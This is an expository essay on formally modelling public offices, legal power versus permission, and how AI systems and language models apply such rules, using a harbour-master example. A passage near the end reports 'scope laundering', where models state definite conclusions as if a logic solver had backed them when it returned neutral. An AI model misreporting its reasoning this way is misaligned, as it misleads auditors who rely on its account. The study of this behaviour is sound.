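holdsAt(F, T) ← happens(A, T′) ∧ T′ < T ∧ initiates(A, F, T′) ∧ not broken(F, T′, T)

A fact holds at a given time if an earlier event made it true and no event since has ended it. So Ana's closure in test 1 remains in effect under Ben, as it did in the Petri net.

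Under the rule, a fact is not yet true at the moment an event starts it, and is still true at the moment an event ends it. So if the mayor's decree takes effect at noon, a notice that Ana signs at exactly noon is valid and one that Ben signs then is not. Artikis and colleagues use this convention in their market. An explorer's duty to report ends at the deadline but still holds at that moment, so the deadline can also trigger a sanction.

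The other version uses C+, a language with a tool that can search for sequences of events leading to a given situation. With n explorers and r rounds of bidding, the longest possible run has 2nr + r + n + 5 steps, which is 22 for three explorers and two rounds. Artikis and colleagues searched for a run of up to 22 steps in which some agent has a power but no permission to use it. They found none, so this can never happen in that market.

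That result was expected, because they had simplified the example by permitting exactly the acts that agents have the power to perform. They stress that power and permission can differ in other societies, but this market contains no case like test 4. A designer could run the same search on the port, where it should find such a case. If it found none, the rules must have merged power with permission somewhere.

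The market is also less useful as an example of changing officeholders, because its agents keep the same roles throughout a run. Letting them switch would require more rules and slow down the C+ tool, which was already too slow for live use, though the event calculus program was fast enough. In both versions, the rules stay fixed while the society runs.

### InstAL and the search through possible histories

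Owen Cliffe first described InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, in full in his doctoral thesis, *Specifying and analysing institutions in multi-agent systems* (2007). *InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016) explains how a later version works. For the port, each cycle would go as follows.

1. Someone does something observable, such as signing a closing notice.
2. Generation rules, which are InstAL's counts-as rules, turn the signing into an institutional event, the closing of the port.
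3. Consequence rules add the fact that the port is closed and remove any facts that the event ends.
4. All other facts carry over to the next state, apart from some that the program works out afresh each time.

An institutional event changes the state only if someone has given the agent the power to bring it about. If the event is not permitted, the program records a violation. The program therefore distinguishes a void notice from a forbidden closure without extra work by the programmer.

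InstAL computes these states by answer set programming. The programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver finds the sets of facts that fit them, each of which is one possible history of the institution. A designer could ask for every history of six events in which someone other than the harbour master closes the port. If the solver finds none, the rules allow no such history of that length. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007), in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, argue that institutions will be really useful only when people can prove such things for all possible encounters, as they do for other safety-critical systems. But the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of events. With ten possible events at each step, six steps give a million histories.

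InstAL has no special notation for roles, so a modeller has to record them as ordinary facts. Padget and colleagues use these facts in two ways in their example of a call for tenders. Publishing a call counts as an official act only if the agent has the role of requester at that moment. But when someone publishes a call, each agent who is a bidder at that time receives a power to register a bid, and the program stores that power under the agent's name.

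The first way is much safer for an office. If the port stored Ana's powers under her name, she would keep any power after noon that the rule for removing her didn't list. Padget and colleagues acknowledge that updating powers when an agent changes roles is cumbersome without extra machinery. Their example includes a fact that becomes true whenever the same agent is both a bidder and the requester. A port could use the same method to detect a harbour master who was also the auditor.

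InstAL can also connect institutions through a "bridge". For example, closing the port under the town's rules could automatically create an entry in the national coastguard's register. The bridge must specify that the town has the power to cause events in the coastguard's institution, so a town could not close a shipping lane just by writing a rule about it.

The rules of an InstAL institution are fixed, so King and colleagues had to extend the language to model amendments and repeals.

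### The harbour master in eFLINT

The language eFLINT can express the office in a few lines. The following version stays close to eFLINT's syntax but leaves out some minor declarations.

```
Var mayor
Var harbour-master
Bool port-closed
Bool told-to-keep-open

Act appoint Related to person
  Holds when mayor(actor)
  Creates harbour-master(person)

Act remove Related to person
  Holds when mayor(actor)
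  Terminates harbour-master(person)

Act close-port
  Holds when harbour-master(actor)
  Conditioned by Not(told-to-keep-open())
  Creates port-closed()

Physical sign-appointment Related to person
  Syncs with appoint(actor, person) When mayor(actor)

Physical sign-removal Related to person
  Syncs with remove(actor, person) When mayor(actor)

Physical sign-closing-notice
  Syncs with close-port(actor) When harbour-master(actor)
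```

"Var" means at most one person can hold the post at a time. Each "Act" is an institutional act, and its "Holds when" and "Conditioned by" lines state when the actor may perform it. Each "Physical" entry is something anybody with a pen can do. The "Syncs with" lines are the counts-as rules. Under the last one, signing a closing notice counts as closing the port when the signer is harbour master.

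Suppose that the port starts open, with a mayor but no harbour master. Four signatures then change the state as follows:

| Event | Harbour master afterwards | Port afterwards | Who can close the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor signs Ana's appointment | Ana | Open | Ana |
| Ana signs a closing notice | Ana | Closed | Ana |
| The mayor signs Ana's removal | Nobody | Closed | Nobody |
| The mayor signs Ben's appointment | Ben | Closed | Ben |

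Ana's and Ben's names do not appear in the code. They enter only through the mayor's decrees, and the rule about closing notices stays the same. The port remains closed after the third and fourth events because a fact in eFLINT stays true until some act ends it. The third row also shows a gap in the Act. If the mayor takes a week to find a successor, nobody can close or reopen the port in a storm during that week.

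A few more lines would let the harbour master reopen the port. Suppose Ben does so and Ana then signs another closing notice, as in test 2. The "When" condition fails, so the port stays open. The program reports no violation, since no rule forbids a private citizen from signing such a notice. For test 4, suppose instead that Ana is still in office and "told-to-keep-open" is true. Her signature closes the port, and the program reports a violation.

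This code cannot pass Test 3 because it records who performs an act but not the capacity in which that person acts. A programmer could add the capacity, but someone would still have to enter it truthfully.

### How a void notice could close the port

A shorter version could easily go wrong. Suppose the programmer leaves out the three "Physical" entries and connects a button on the AI system's screen directly to "close-port". If Ana presses the button at 1 pm, the program reports a violation but the port still closes, even though the line "Holds when harbour-master(actor)" seems to protect it.

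*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* explains why. Since its third version, eFLINT has let acts take effect even when the actor isn't allowed to perform them. The designers made this change to keep power separate from permission, and it is what makes test 4 come out right. The price is that the programmer has to write the limits of a power into the effect itself:

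`Creates port-closed() When harbour-master(actor)`

Unlike eFLINT, InstAL by default gives no effect to an act performed without power. Someone who learned InstAL first could easily write eFLINT code that mistakenly lets every former harbour master close the port.

With the keyword "Var", Carla automatically replaces Ben if the mayor appoints her without removing him. The program goes by the order in which decrees reach it, so it can break the sensible rule that a later decree prevails. If the mayor appoints Carla and then Ben, but a slow connection delays Carla's decree until after Ben's arrives, the program makes Carla harbour master.

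A third problem is that eFLINT accepts direct statements of fact. Anyone who can send the program the line `+harbour-master(Carla)` can make Carla harbour master without a decree. The designers recommend that an application restrict which inputs it accepts, partly to stop people from granting themselves authorisations. The port's application would then accept reports of signatures but not statements about who holds which office.

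### Where should an exception go?

Suppose the town now decides that a closing notice signed for an emergency drill shouldn't keep ships out. The programmer could add a permission for ships to enter a closed port during a drill, or a rule that a notice signed for a drill doesn't close the port. Either change would let ships enter.

Boella and van der Torre compare such choices by putting both kinds of norm into one framework. They describe the normative system as if it were an agent whose goals are the regulative norms, such as duties, and whose beliefs are the constitutive ones. "X counts as Y in context C" then means that the system believes Y follows from X and C together. Beliefs and goals are both conditional rules that the same logic can process. They adjusted that logic so that a fact doesn't count as itself. Otherwise, Ana's physical signature would also be a legal category.

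Their example is a fenced field. A legal system could forbid people to enter fenced fields, or it could have one rule that makes a fenced field count as property and another that forbids trespassing on property. Both designs yield the same violations in the same situations. In the second, "property" is a middle term of the kind Ross described, which requires an extra rule but makes later changes easier.

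The designs differ in how they handle exceptions. Fenced fields near a river can still be property even if the law lets people enter them. But if the law doesn't count those fields as property, all the other legal effects of ownership disappear too.

The two approaches also give different results for the drill. With an added permission, the port is officially closed during the drill, so the AI system should set the signals to "closed", and any refund of berth fees that depends on a closure is owed. With a rule that a drill notice does not close the port, the signals should stay at "open" and no such refund is owed. The town presumably wants the second result. A system with only duties and permissions could not express that result directly, because it does not represent the port's closure as a separate fact.

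### How the systems compare

| System | Roles separate from holders | Power separate from permission | Void acts | Rule change | Automated checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISLANDER and AMELI | Yes | No | The software enforces the scripts instead | Scripts are fixed | Tools check a specification before use |
| OMNI | Yes, with a contract for each holder | Its norms are duties, permissions and prohibitions | No separate category | Designers can revise explicit norms | Designers can compare behaviour with the model |
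| Norm-governed societies | Yes, but holders never change in the market example | Yes | No effect | Rules are fixed during a run | Searches for past and future states |
| InstAL | Only through facts that the modeller adds | Yes | No effect | Rules are fixed, except in the extension by King and colleagues | Searches all histories up to a chosen length |
| eFLINT | Only through facts that the programmer adds | Yes | Take effect unless the programmer adds a condition | Programmers can add rules while it runs | Checks live cases; a newer version can search histories |

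The designs that represent roles most carefully have no separate notion of power, while InstAL and eFLINT represent powers but leave the programmer to define roles. Having to define roles is a fairly small problem, since the port needed only one line to declare its office. Adding powers to a system that lacks them would be harder, because every act would need a new test of whether it takes effect.

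The entry on rule change for eFLINT needs qualifying because, although a programmer can add a rule while the program runs, the language doesn't check whether anyone had the power to make that rule. In test 6, the mayor's decree is void, but if a programmer typed it in, Ana would gain the power to dismiss the auditor.

### eFLINT in use

According to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, eleven software systems have used eFLINT, most of them prototypes. One prototype helps civil servants decide cases. It shows them and the citizens involved what each may or must do next, and its on-screen buttons change when the rules change.

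The most advanced application is a Dutch data exchange platform, which launched in October 2025 as part of a programme that the infrastructure ministry manages. The platform uses eFLINT to check transactions against European privacy law and the platform's own rules. In April 2026 those rules came to 1,543 lines. The most complex of four test cases took 3.7 seconds with the newer version of eFLINT, which translates the rules for an answer set solver, and 19.5 seconds with the original.

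The designers acknowledge gaps in the language, some of which matter for disputes over an office. For example, it has no explicit way to rank conflicting norms, so a programmer would have to work out in advance whether the Act's protection for the auditor overrides a later decree.

The two versions also handle ties differently. Suppose a programmer writes the rule "anyone with a signed decree is harbour master unless someone else is", and both Ben and Carla have signed decrees. The original version makes one of them harbour master, and users can't predict which. The newer version returns two answers, one with Ben in office and one with Carla, so an AI system could recognise the dispute. The designers are also exploring a third approach, which would mark both claims as unknown.

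For the port, it would help if the program could then pause and request input. The original version can do this when the programmer declares a fact "open", meaning that its truth depends on something outside the program, such as a court's register. If the program needs an open fact that it doesn't have, it pauses and requests the fact instead of assuming it is false. The newer version doesn't support open facts yet, so it can detect the tie but can't pause to request input about it. The original version can pause, but it might break the tie arbitrarily.

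Lawyers without programming experience can't easily use eFLINT, and its designers plan to test whether generative AI can help translate laws into it. Neither version can yet report which rules and events made a fact true. The original keeps a history of past states, so if the AI system refused Ana's afternoon notice, an auditor could find when she stopped being harbour master but would have to trace the rules behind that change by hand.

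## What if someone can still do what the office no longer empowers them to do?

Ana's power to close the port ends at noon on 1 June, but her login works until somebody cancels it. If nobody has cancelled it by 1 pm, she can still send the AI system a correctly signed closing notice. Hohfeld warned against confusing legal power with the physical power to act, and in test 2 Ana has only the physical power.

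Someone can also leave an office and keep its powers. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, cite canon law, under which priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but may not use them. A sacrament from a former priest can therefore still take effect, unlike a closing notice from a former harbour master.

Computer systems tend to hide these differences. When a database administrator grants a user a "privilege", the same command both permits the user to do something and makes it possible. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, call this a common simplification in access control that fails to separate material from institutional matters.

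The same four researchers, at the University of Amsterdam, then built a model that separates them. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, they look for mismatches between what agents can do and what they have the power or duty to do. The paper cites the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the platform Hugging Face as a motivation.

### A process and a list of powers

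The model has two layers. The operational layer is a Petri net, the kind of diagram used earlier to explain why Ana's May notice stays in force under Ben. The tokens stand for resources or conditions, and the transitions are actions. An action is possible when every place it takes tokens from holds enough of them. An action can also check for a token without removing it.

The modeller assigns each action to the agents who can perform it. These agents can choose not to perform it even when it is possible, and duties would be pointless without that choice.

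The institutional layer is a list of the currently active powers and duties. Each belongs to a named agent and concerns a particular action. Rules of the form "when this action happens, add that power" or "remove that duty" update the list. Every action moves tokens and may also change the list. A configuration is the arrangement of tokens and the contents of the list at one moment. A "governed net" is the process with its agents, rules and starting arrangement.

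Write pow(a, t) for "a has the power to do t" and duty(a, t) for "a has a duty to do t". The main definitions are:

- **Ability:** can(a, t) is true if the modeller has assigned t to a and the tokens allow t now.
- **Formal institutional legitimacy:** whenever can(a, t) is true, a has an active power that covers t.
- **Operational groundedness:** whenever pow(a, t) or duty(a, t) is active, it covers at least one action that a can perform now or might still be able to perform later.
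- **Alignment:** a configuration is aligned if it is both legitimate and grounded. A governed net is aligned if every configuration it can reach is aligned.

The word "covers" allows for several ways of using one power. A harbour master might be able to close the port by online or paper notice, and the power would be grounded as long as either remained possible.

"Legitimate" has a narrow meaning here because the model has no prohibitions. When Ana closes the port against the mayor's order in test 4, the closure counts as legitimate because she has the power to close it. The definition is also demanding, since it requires a corresponding power for every ability. Sileno et al. point out that rules can permit or forbid smoking although nobody needs an institutional power to smoke. If a modeller included smoking among the actions, every smoker would have an illegitimate ability, so it makes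 sense to include only actions with official consequences.

### The broker and the missing goods

The paper's example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. The owner, who had left it with a franchise that later changed hands, alleged that neither the money nor the Lego came back. In the simplified version, an owner gives goods to a broker to sell. The owner can end the arrangement, and if the broker becomes insolvent, a creditor can seize the goods. The researchers assume for convenience that the goods then fall into the broker's estate and that the broker's power to sell lapses. They don't claim that real consignment law works this way.

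At the start, the owner has the powers to instruct the broker and to terminate the arrangement, the broker has the power to sell, and the creditor has the power to make the broker bankrupt.

| Action | Agent | Effect on the process | Effect on powers and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Owner | Makes a sale possible while the goods and the mandate last | The broker gains a duty to sell, and the owner's power to instruct ends |
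| Sell | Broker | Uses up the goods | The broker's duty to sell ends |
| Terminate | Owner | Uses up the mandate | The broker's power to sell and the owner's power to terminate end |
| Bankrupt | Creditor | Lets the creditor seize the goods if they are still there | The creditor gains the power to seize, and the broker's power to sell and the creditor's power to bankrupt end |
| Seize | Creditor | Uses up the goods | The creditor's power to seize ends |

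The rules look sensible one at a time, but some sequences of actions lead to trouble.

After a broker sells goods on the owner's instructions, the broker still has the power to sell them, even though they are gone. This power is ungrounded, and no rule ends it until the owner terminates it or a creditor makes the broker bankrupt.

If the creditor makes the broker bankrupt before the sale, the broker loses the power to sell. But the goods are still in the shop, and the mandate token is still in its place because only termination removes it. The broker can still sell once the owner has given the instruction, whether before or after the bankruptcy. This is an illegitimate ability with the same structure as Ana's working login.

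If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker still has a duty to sell them but no way to do it, which makes the duty ungrounded. Terminating after the instruction leaves the same impossible duty, because the termination rule removes the broker's power but not the duty.

All of these mismatches can arise without anyone misbehaving. They depend on the order in which people act, so a designer who checks each rule separately could easily miss them. If the number of tokens has an upper limit, there are finitely many configurations, and a computer could in principle examine them all. The paper leaves efficient methods for this to future work.

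Between the bankruptcy and the seizure, the broker has a duty to sell but no legal power to do so. Under the model's definitions, the broker's ability to sell is illegitimate, but the duty still counts as grounded because the broker can physically hand over the goods and take the money. A duty that someone could perform only without legal power seems like a separate defect, which the definitions miss. A designer would have to add a check for it.

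### Why changing the rules cannot remove an ability

The main result shows where a designer can repair each kind of mismatch. It relies on a lemma that the abilities an agent can acquire don't depend on the rules.

The proof relies on the fact that the list of powers and duties, which is updated after each action, doesn't affect whether the next action is possible. Any sequence of actions that the process allows without the rules can therefore also happen with them, and any sequence that happens with the rules is one that the process allows by itself. So the same arrangements of tokens are reachable under any set of rules, and abilities depend only on those arrangements and on which actions each agent can perform.

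The theorem follows from the shape of the two definitions. Each is a conditional, "if A, then B", with A in one layer and B in the other. A mismatch occurs when A is true and B is false, so a designer can repair it by making A false or by making B true:

| Mismatch | Take something away | Add something |
|---|---|---|
| Ability without power | Change the process so that the agent can't act | Change the rules to give the agent the power |
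| Power or duty without ability | Change the rules to end the power or duty | Change the process so that the agent can act |

The researchers accept only repairs that remove something, unless there is an independent reason to add something. Otherwise a designer could fix the bankrupt broker's illegitimate ability to sell by restoring the broker's power to sell. At the port, the same kind of repair would make Ana harbour master again whenever she signed a notice.

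With that restriction, the process has to change if someone can do something without having the power to do it, and the rules have to change if someone has a leftover power or duty. If the town council responded to test 2 by passing a stricter Port Act, Ana could still send her notice.

If an AI system read the Act before it obeyed anyone, a change in the Act would change what Ana could get done. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the system's check would be part of the process. The lemma holds because the rules are, by design, a monitor that records powers and duties without blocking any action. A modeller who wanted the system to refuse Ana's notice would have to include the refusal in the Petri net, for instance as a token that the system looks for before it acts. I find this useful more than surprising, because it forces the designer to say which component stops Ana and what information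 it uses.

A process in which nobody can do anything and nobody has any powers or duties is perfectly aligned, as would be a port with no harbour master and no way to close it. Because alignment alone is so easy to achieve, the designer also has to list the outcomes that must remain possible. For the broker, these are sale of the goods, termination by the owner, and seizure by the creditor.

The researchers repaired the example by hand. They left to future work a general method for finding repairs and the question of how hard that problem is for a computer. In their repair, selling, terminating and bankruptcy each use up the mandate, so only one of them can happen. Each also ends the broker's duty to sell and all the powers that existed at the start, though bankruptcy still gives the creditor the power to seize. The owner can give an instruction only while the mandate exists. With these changes,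 every reachable configuration is aligned, and any of the three outcomes can still occur.

The drawback is that a broker who has sold the goods can no longer go bankrupt, because the sale has used up the token that bankruptcy needs. This is tolerable if "bankrupt" means only a bankruptcy that affects these goods, but no designer can stop a real company from failing. A repair in the process works only for the parts the designer controls. At the port, the designer controls the AI system's login screen but can't stop Ana from signing by hand.

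### Test 2: Ana's notice at 1 pm

The relevant actions for the port are closing and reopening it through the AI system. Ana can do either with her login, and Ben can do either with his. The model has to include reopening because otherwise the power to close would count as ungrounded as soon as the port was closed.

Noon also has to be modelled as an action, since powers change only when an action happens. The port's clock is the natural agent. Under the strict definition of legitimacy, the clock needs a power to strike noon, which the modeller can supply at the start and remove afterwards.

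At noon, a rule removes Ana's powers and adds Ben's. The rule has to name them both, because powers in this model belong to agents, not to offices. When Ben retires, someone will have to write another rule. Carmo and Pacheco's way of attaching duties to a role would avoid this if someone extended it to powers.

Assume Ben's login starts working at noon. The port can be open or closed, before noon or after, which gives four configurations. The two before noon are aligned, but the two after noon are not, because Ana can still close an open port or reopen a closed one. The table shows what happens with and without repairs.

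| Time and circumstances | Whose login works | Who has the power to close and reopen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | Ana's | Ana | Aligned |
| 1 pm, and nobody has cancelled Ana's login | Ana's and Ben's | Ben | Ana has an ability without a power |
| 1 pm, and Ana's login stopped working at noon | Ben's | Ben | Aligned |
| 1 pm, and Ana's login stopped working but no rule ended her power | Ben's | Ana and Ben | Ana has a power without an ability |

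The mismatch in the second row needs a repair in the process, most simply by making noon use up the token for Ana's login so that her access ends automatically. The mismatch in the last row needs a change to the rules that ends Ana's power at noon. She can't use that power through the system, but leaving it in the records is risky. If someone later restored her login so she could look up an old file, the records would show her as entitled to close the port.

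Ending access when people leave is already standard practice. *Personnel Security (PS)*, part of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, requires organisations to disable a departing employee's access and revoke the person's credentials. Each organisation sets its own deadline for disabling access. A port with a one-day deadline could leave Ana's access working at 1 pm and still meet it. A further requirement to automate such steps applies only to Class D systems.

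Under the same requirements, organisations must keep access to the information and systems the departing employee controlled. This protects Ben, because if Ana alone had the password to the signals, cancelling her account without a replacement would leave him in office but unable to do the job.

An AI system that answers to an office could instead check, before it acts on a closing notice, that the register of decrees lists the sender as the current harbour master. Ana could then keep a login for other purposes, for example if she stayed on as an adviser. That would be a transfer to another post, and FedRAMP asks organisations to review a transferred employee's access and change it as needed, which may not mean removing it. The check also works for notices that arrive on paper or by email, where there is no login to cancel.

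The register can be out of date, however. If a clerk does not enter the decree of 1 June until 3 pm, the system will obey Ana and refuse Ben until then. With the check, the system relies on a prompt entry by the clerk instead of a cancelled login. This is still an improvement, because one entry can correct every channel at once.

Neither repair necessarily covers work that Ana has passed on to others. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that delegated agents can carry on after circumstances change. If Ana gave an assistant its own credentials in May, it might still be sending notices in June. The modeller would need a token for those credentials too, and it would have to be removed at noon. The May notice in test 1 should still stand, because Ana completed that act while in office.

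### When the new officeholder has no login yet

Suppose that Ben's login won't work until the technician returns on Monday. The earlier paper by Marino and colleagues gives a way to measure the resulting imbalance by applying the Shapley–Shubik index, from the study of voting, to workflows. Agents join a group one at a time in random order, and an agent's score is the probability that the group becomes able to finish the job when that agent joins. In one of the paper's examples, three agents can perform the first two steps of a job but only one of them can perform the last, so that agent scores 1 and the others score 0.

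At 1 pm, only Ana can work the signals, so she scores 1 for closing the port and Ben scores 0, although Ben has all the legal power. The index measures only ability, so it would give the same scores at 11 am, when they would be no cause for concern. Detecting the change requires comparing abilities with legal powers.

The definition of groundedness doesn't help Ben here. His power counts as grounded because the technician might give him a working login later. The researchers acknowledge that groundedness means only that someone may be able to act in future. A login on Monday would be too late for a storm on Saturday. A port would want a stricter condition for urgent powers, for example that the harbour master can always close the port within minutes.

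### What is the notice worth?

The model detects that Ana has an ability she shouldn't have, but it does not determine whether the port is closed if she uses that ability. When an agent performs an action, the model's rules change the list of powers and duties whether or not the agent had the power to perform it.

A modeller could avoid this problem by treating "Ana closes the port before noon" and "Ana closes the port after noon" as separate actions, and attaching legal consequences only to the earlier one. A simpler approach is to use a counts-as rule that requires the signer to be harbour master, which languages such as eFLINT and InstAL can express. Under that rule, Ana's notice is void and the port stays open.

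The AI system should therefore leave the signals at "open". If it switched them to "closed", a court might protect captains who relied on the display, as under the de facto officer doctrine, and the system's mistake would then have given a void notice some legal effect. The system should also report that Ana's login still works, because she or anyone with her password can try again.

The model also assumes a single institutional state and a single set of rules with all conflicts already resolved, which would be a limitation if the national coastguard were involved. The town and the coastguard may recognise different people as entitled to close the port, perhaps because the coastguard updates its register a day late. At 1 pm Ana would still be able to close the port, and she would have the power to do so under the coastguard's rules but not under the town's. The model would need a separate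 list for each institution, much as Jones and Sergot's logic has a separate operator for each.

A void notice can still contain useful information. Ana knows the port better than Ben does, and she may have signed because she saw a storm coming. The system can forward her notice to Ben as a warning, and he can close the port himself if he agrees.

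## Can language models apply these distinctions?

To treat Ana's afternoon notice as void and still forward it to Ben as a storm warning, a system has to understand what the notice says. The formal systems described so far can't do this, because they work on symbols that someone has already entered. A language model, an AI program trained to read and write ordinary text, can take in the notice, the decrees and the Port Act as they stand. Designers can combine such a model with a formal account in three ways:

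- The model translates the Act and the facts into formal rules, and a solver, a program that derives what follows from them, works out the answer.
- The model decides what to do, and a separate program checks each proposed action against formal rules before it takes effect.
- The model receives the distinctions as text, such as a paragraph explaining that a former harbour master's notice is void, and applies them itself.

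A solver can make valid inferences from a bad translation, and a checking program can use an outdated record. A model that works from text alone can misapply the text, or disregard it when someone makes a clever enough argument.

### When the translation is wrong

Suppose the Act contains the sentence "The harbour master must sign a closing notice". This is a condition of validity, so a notice without that signature closes nothing. With n for "the closing notice is signed" and k for "the port is closed", the right translation is the rule used earlier:

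(holds(a, hm) ∧ E(a:hm, n)) ⇒c k

A model that took "must" as the sign of a duty might write two rules instead:

- issued ⇒c k. Issuing a closing notice closes the port.
- O_hm n. The harbour master has a duty to sign it.

Under this translation, a deckhand can close the port by issuing an unsigned notice, and the solver reports only that the harbour master neglected a duty. The solver's inferences are valid, but the translation treats as a breach of duty what Bulygin called a nullity, an act without legal effect.

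*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) gives some reason to expect this mistake. It found that words of obligation made language models more likely to judge that a sentence expressed an obligation. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes a task close to what the port would need. Eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, translated 22 passages of an Australian telecommunications code into rules with exceptions. These models are also out of date. In the detailed comparison with an expert translation, they labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time. They had more trouble with whole rules. The best set-ups reproduced 36 of the experts' 52, though some of the models' extra rules were reasonable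 readings that the experts had left out. Typical errors were missing or superfluous conditions, "and" in place of "or", and cross-references to things that didn't exist.

One passage lets a supplier close a customer's complaint only with the customer's consent or after certain other steps. A model listed the permissions but omitted the general prohibition to which they are exceptions. Even the correct translation is incomplete, because the notation has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission but none for power. The translation implies that a supplier who closes a complaint without consent or the other steps does wrong. The notation can't express whether the complaint is then closed, which is the question that separates test 4 from test 5.

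Human translators disagree too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Even after they had agreed on a vocabulary, only 26% to 53% of their rules matched in meaning. A model's translation that differs from the expert version may therefore be a mistake or a different reading of the law.

Data for training better translators may not mark the distinction either. *ANNOTARES* (2026), a collection of German statutory sentences, labels each word as part of a legal condition, part of a legal consequence, or neither. "The harbour master may close the port" confers a power and "the harbour master may moor a launch at the town quay" gives a permission, but both would get the same labels. *LexRel* (2025) has a much finer scheme, with 265 types of legal relation and 1,140 expert-annotated examples from Chinese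 civil cases. It records who stands in each relation to whom, as Hohfeld wanted, but its cases are not about the powers of public offices.

### Does a solver improve the answers?

The best evidence comes from tax law, where answers are easy to mark. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on SARA, a set of American tax problems. It has 276 yes-or-no questions about whether a claim follows from the statute and 100 questions about how much tax someone owes. The models were given the statute and first answered directly. They then translated only the facts of each case into the logic language Prolog, and a solver combined these facts with an existing hand-coded version of the statute.

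On the amount of tax owed, GPT-4o scored 10% when answering directly and 82% with the solver. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, gained less, from 81% to 88%. On the yes-or-no questions, the solver lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 87%.

The researchers then changed numbers in the statute and in the cases. The table gives averages over the twelve models, calculated from their results.

| Question and method | Original version | Changed statute and cases |
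|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions involving sums, direct answer | 93% | 78% |
| Yes-or-no questions involving sums, with solver | 94% | 92% |
| Tax owed, direct answer | 58% | 50% |
| Tax owed, with solver | 83% | 80% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the fall in direct answers to memory. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original wording of a SARA problem from close paraphrases, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. Memory may not explain the whole fall, because the false claims in the changed yes-or-no questions were often within 5% of the right amount and so harder to reject. Still, the result matters for an office whose powers can change, because a model that had learned the old Port Act might go on applying it after an amendment. A solver would apply the new Act, provided someone had updated the coded version, as the researchers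 did.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gives models the hardest part of the job, which is working from the text of the rules rather than a version coded by hand. Of its 6,232 tasks, 5,314 concern state housing law, and the rest cover federal tax, airline baggage fees and immigration appeals. Models either answered directly or translated both the rules and the facts into Prolog. On a small set of especially hard tax calculations, the best result was 44%, from OpenAI's o3. On hard baggage problems, o3 scored about 19% when it wrote Prolog without examples and 91% when it first saw some worked examples. Examples didn't help everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 on hard yes-or-no tax questions when it answered directly, but only 29 when it wrote Prolog with examples.

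Dou and colleagues examined cases that three leading models of the time had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax, models often chose the right rule but recorded the facts wrongly, for example by mistaking who depended on whom. At the port, the first kind of error would be missing the clause that protects the auditor, and the second would be recording Ana as harbour master at 1 pm.

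A program's failure to run can be an advantage, because a system that has no answer can ask for help. Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce figures from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) for questions about tax owed. When GPT-5 answered directly, it got 76% right and 24% wrong. When it wrote Prolog, it got 53% right and 13% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. A port might well accept fewer right answers about dismissals in order to get fewer wrong ones, but prefer direct answers about tide tables.

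More recent work has greatly improved on these translations. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, October 2026) describes a system that turns tax forms and their instructions into programs. It compares each cell of a form with returns that people have written, then repairs the part of the program responsible for any error. The best language model alone reached 66% accuracy, while the full system got all 51 held-out returns right. However, the method needs worked examples with known answers. Ports don't have thousands of examples showing which notices are void, so someone would have to write them.

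### Claiming to have used the solver

Models can also report a result without working through the logic. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 610 pairs, each consisting of a clause P from a confidentiality agreement and a claim H. H follows from P if P ∧ ¬H can't be true, and contradicts P if P ∧ H can't be true. Otherwise, the right answer is "neutral".

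Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63% when it classified the pairs directly, and 83% when it translated them into logic and predicted what a solver would conclude. When a real solver ran the translations, the score was 75%, so predicting the solver's output worked better than running the solver, at least by the benchmark's marking.

The higher score comes with a drawback, because all five models sometimes gave a definite conclusion when the solver, run on the same formulas, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate was 29% without invalid inputs. An auditor who wants to know why the port's system refused Ana should therefore check the solver's log, because the model's account of having applied the rules may be false.

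The solver was often too cautious, because legal texts leave much unsaid and a solver can't use an assumption that nobody has written down. When asked to write such assumptions down, models sometimes made things up. One clause required each party to return materials within a number of days that was left blank, and a model's translation added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause didn't contain.

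Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, and that a lawyer then accept or reject them. This would suit the port, whose closure didn't follow in Jones and Sergot's logic until someone added the rule that certain marks on an official form count as Ana's signing. A system could find the missing rule and ask the town's lawyer about it before the first storm.

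### What nobody has tested

These benchmarks rely mostly on inferences about duties and permissions, and models haven't fully mastered even those. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best models it tested did not consistently infer that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which follows in one step from the principle that obligations don't conflict. They had particular trouble with negation, and an argument's subject matter affected how they judged its logic.

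At least one test of language models has used Hohfeld's scheme. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga) draws on a database of 377 provisions from three treaties on marine biodiversity. Experts sorted each provision into one of Hohfeld's eight positions and recorded who holds that position and whom it affects. Four models then had to find the provisions relevant to 15 legal questions. Of the provisions the best model returned, 77% were relevant, but it found only 53% of the relevant ones. The original study, *A Hohfeldian Knowledge Base for LLM-Assisted Legal Information Retrieval* (2025), concluded that the Hohfeldian structure helps models avoid irrelevant provisions.

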